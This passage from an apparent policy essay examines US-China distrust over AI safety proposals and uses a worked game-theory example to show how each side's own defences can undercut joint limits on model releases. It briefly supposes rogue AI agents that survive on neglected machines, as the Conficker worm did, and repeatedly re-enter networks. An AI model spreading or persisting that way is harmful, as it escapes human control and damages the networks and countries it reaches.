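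Many in Beijing have the opposite suspicion, that Americans talk about safety to hold China back, and American officials have given them good evidence. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that on 9 September, less than two weeks before he proposed the alert system, Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. A Chinese official who read that statement, and then the chip rule, might wonder why Bessent was asking Beijing to report its accidents.

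The danger could be real despite this suspicion. Bessent can want to win the race and also fear rogue agents, and so can his Chinese counterparts. But the suspicion makes each side's statements nearly useless as evidence of what it would accept. Each government would learn more if the other gave up something valuable. Washington could apply a release limit to an American model before asking China to limit its own models, or Beijing could delay a Chinese model that failed a published test. Neither had done this by early December, days before the leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami.

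### The temptation to build defences alone

Each government can also protect itself without an agreement. It can repair software, clear infected machines and build AI that hunts rogue agents. None of this depends on the other side's honesty, and officials can present these measures at home as a sign of strength.

This could weaken the case for limits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each country gains 6 by publishing its best models, and that each country's releases cause an expected loss of 5 in both countries. If both publish, each scores 6 minus 10, or −4. If neither publishes, each scores 0. A country that stops alone scores −5, because it gives up its own gain and still suffers from the other's releases. So both keep publishing, even though their shared exposure means each would be 4 points better off under an agreement to stop.

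Now suppose each country can pay 2 for defences that halve its losses. If both are going to publish anyway, the defences are worth buying, because they raise each country's score from −4 to −1. But once both have paid, each gains 6 from publishing and loses only 5, so neither wants the joint limit any longer. Both would have done better to agree to the limit at the start and not buy the defences.

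If the defences are weaker than expected, or agents improve faster than the defences do, the agreement becomes attractive again. Governments may not learn this until after an outbreak. Defences also protect the two countries much better than they protect everyone else. Agents could survive, as Conficker did, on neglected machines in countries that can't afford to hunt them, and try to enter American and Chinese networks again each time somebody discovers a new flaw. Washington and Beijing would then have a strong reason to help those countries clear their machines, and could do so together without giving up any of their own models.
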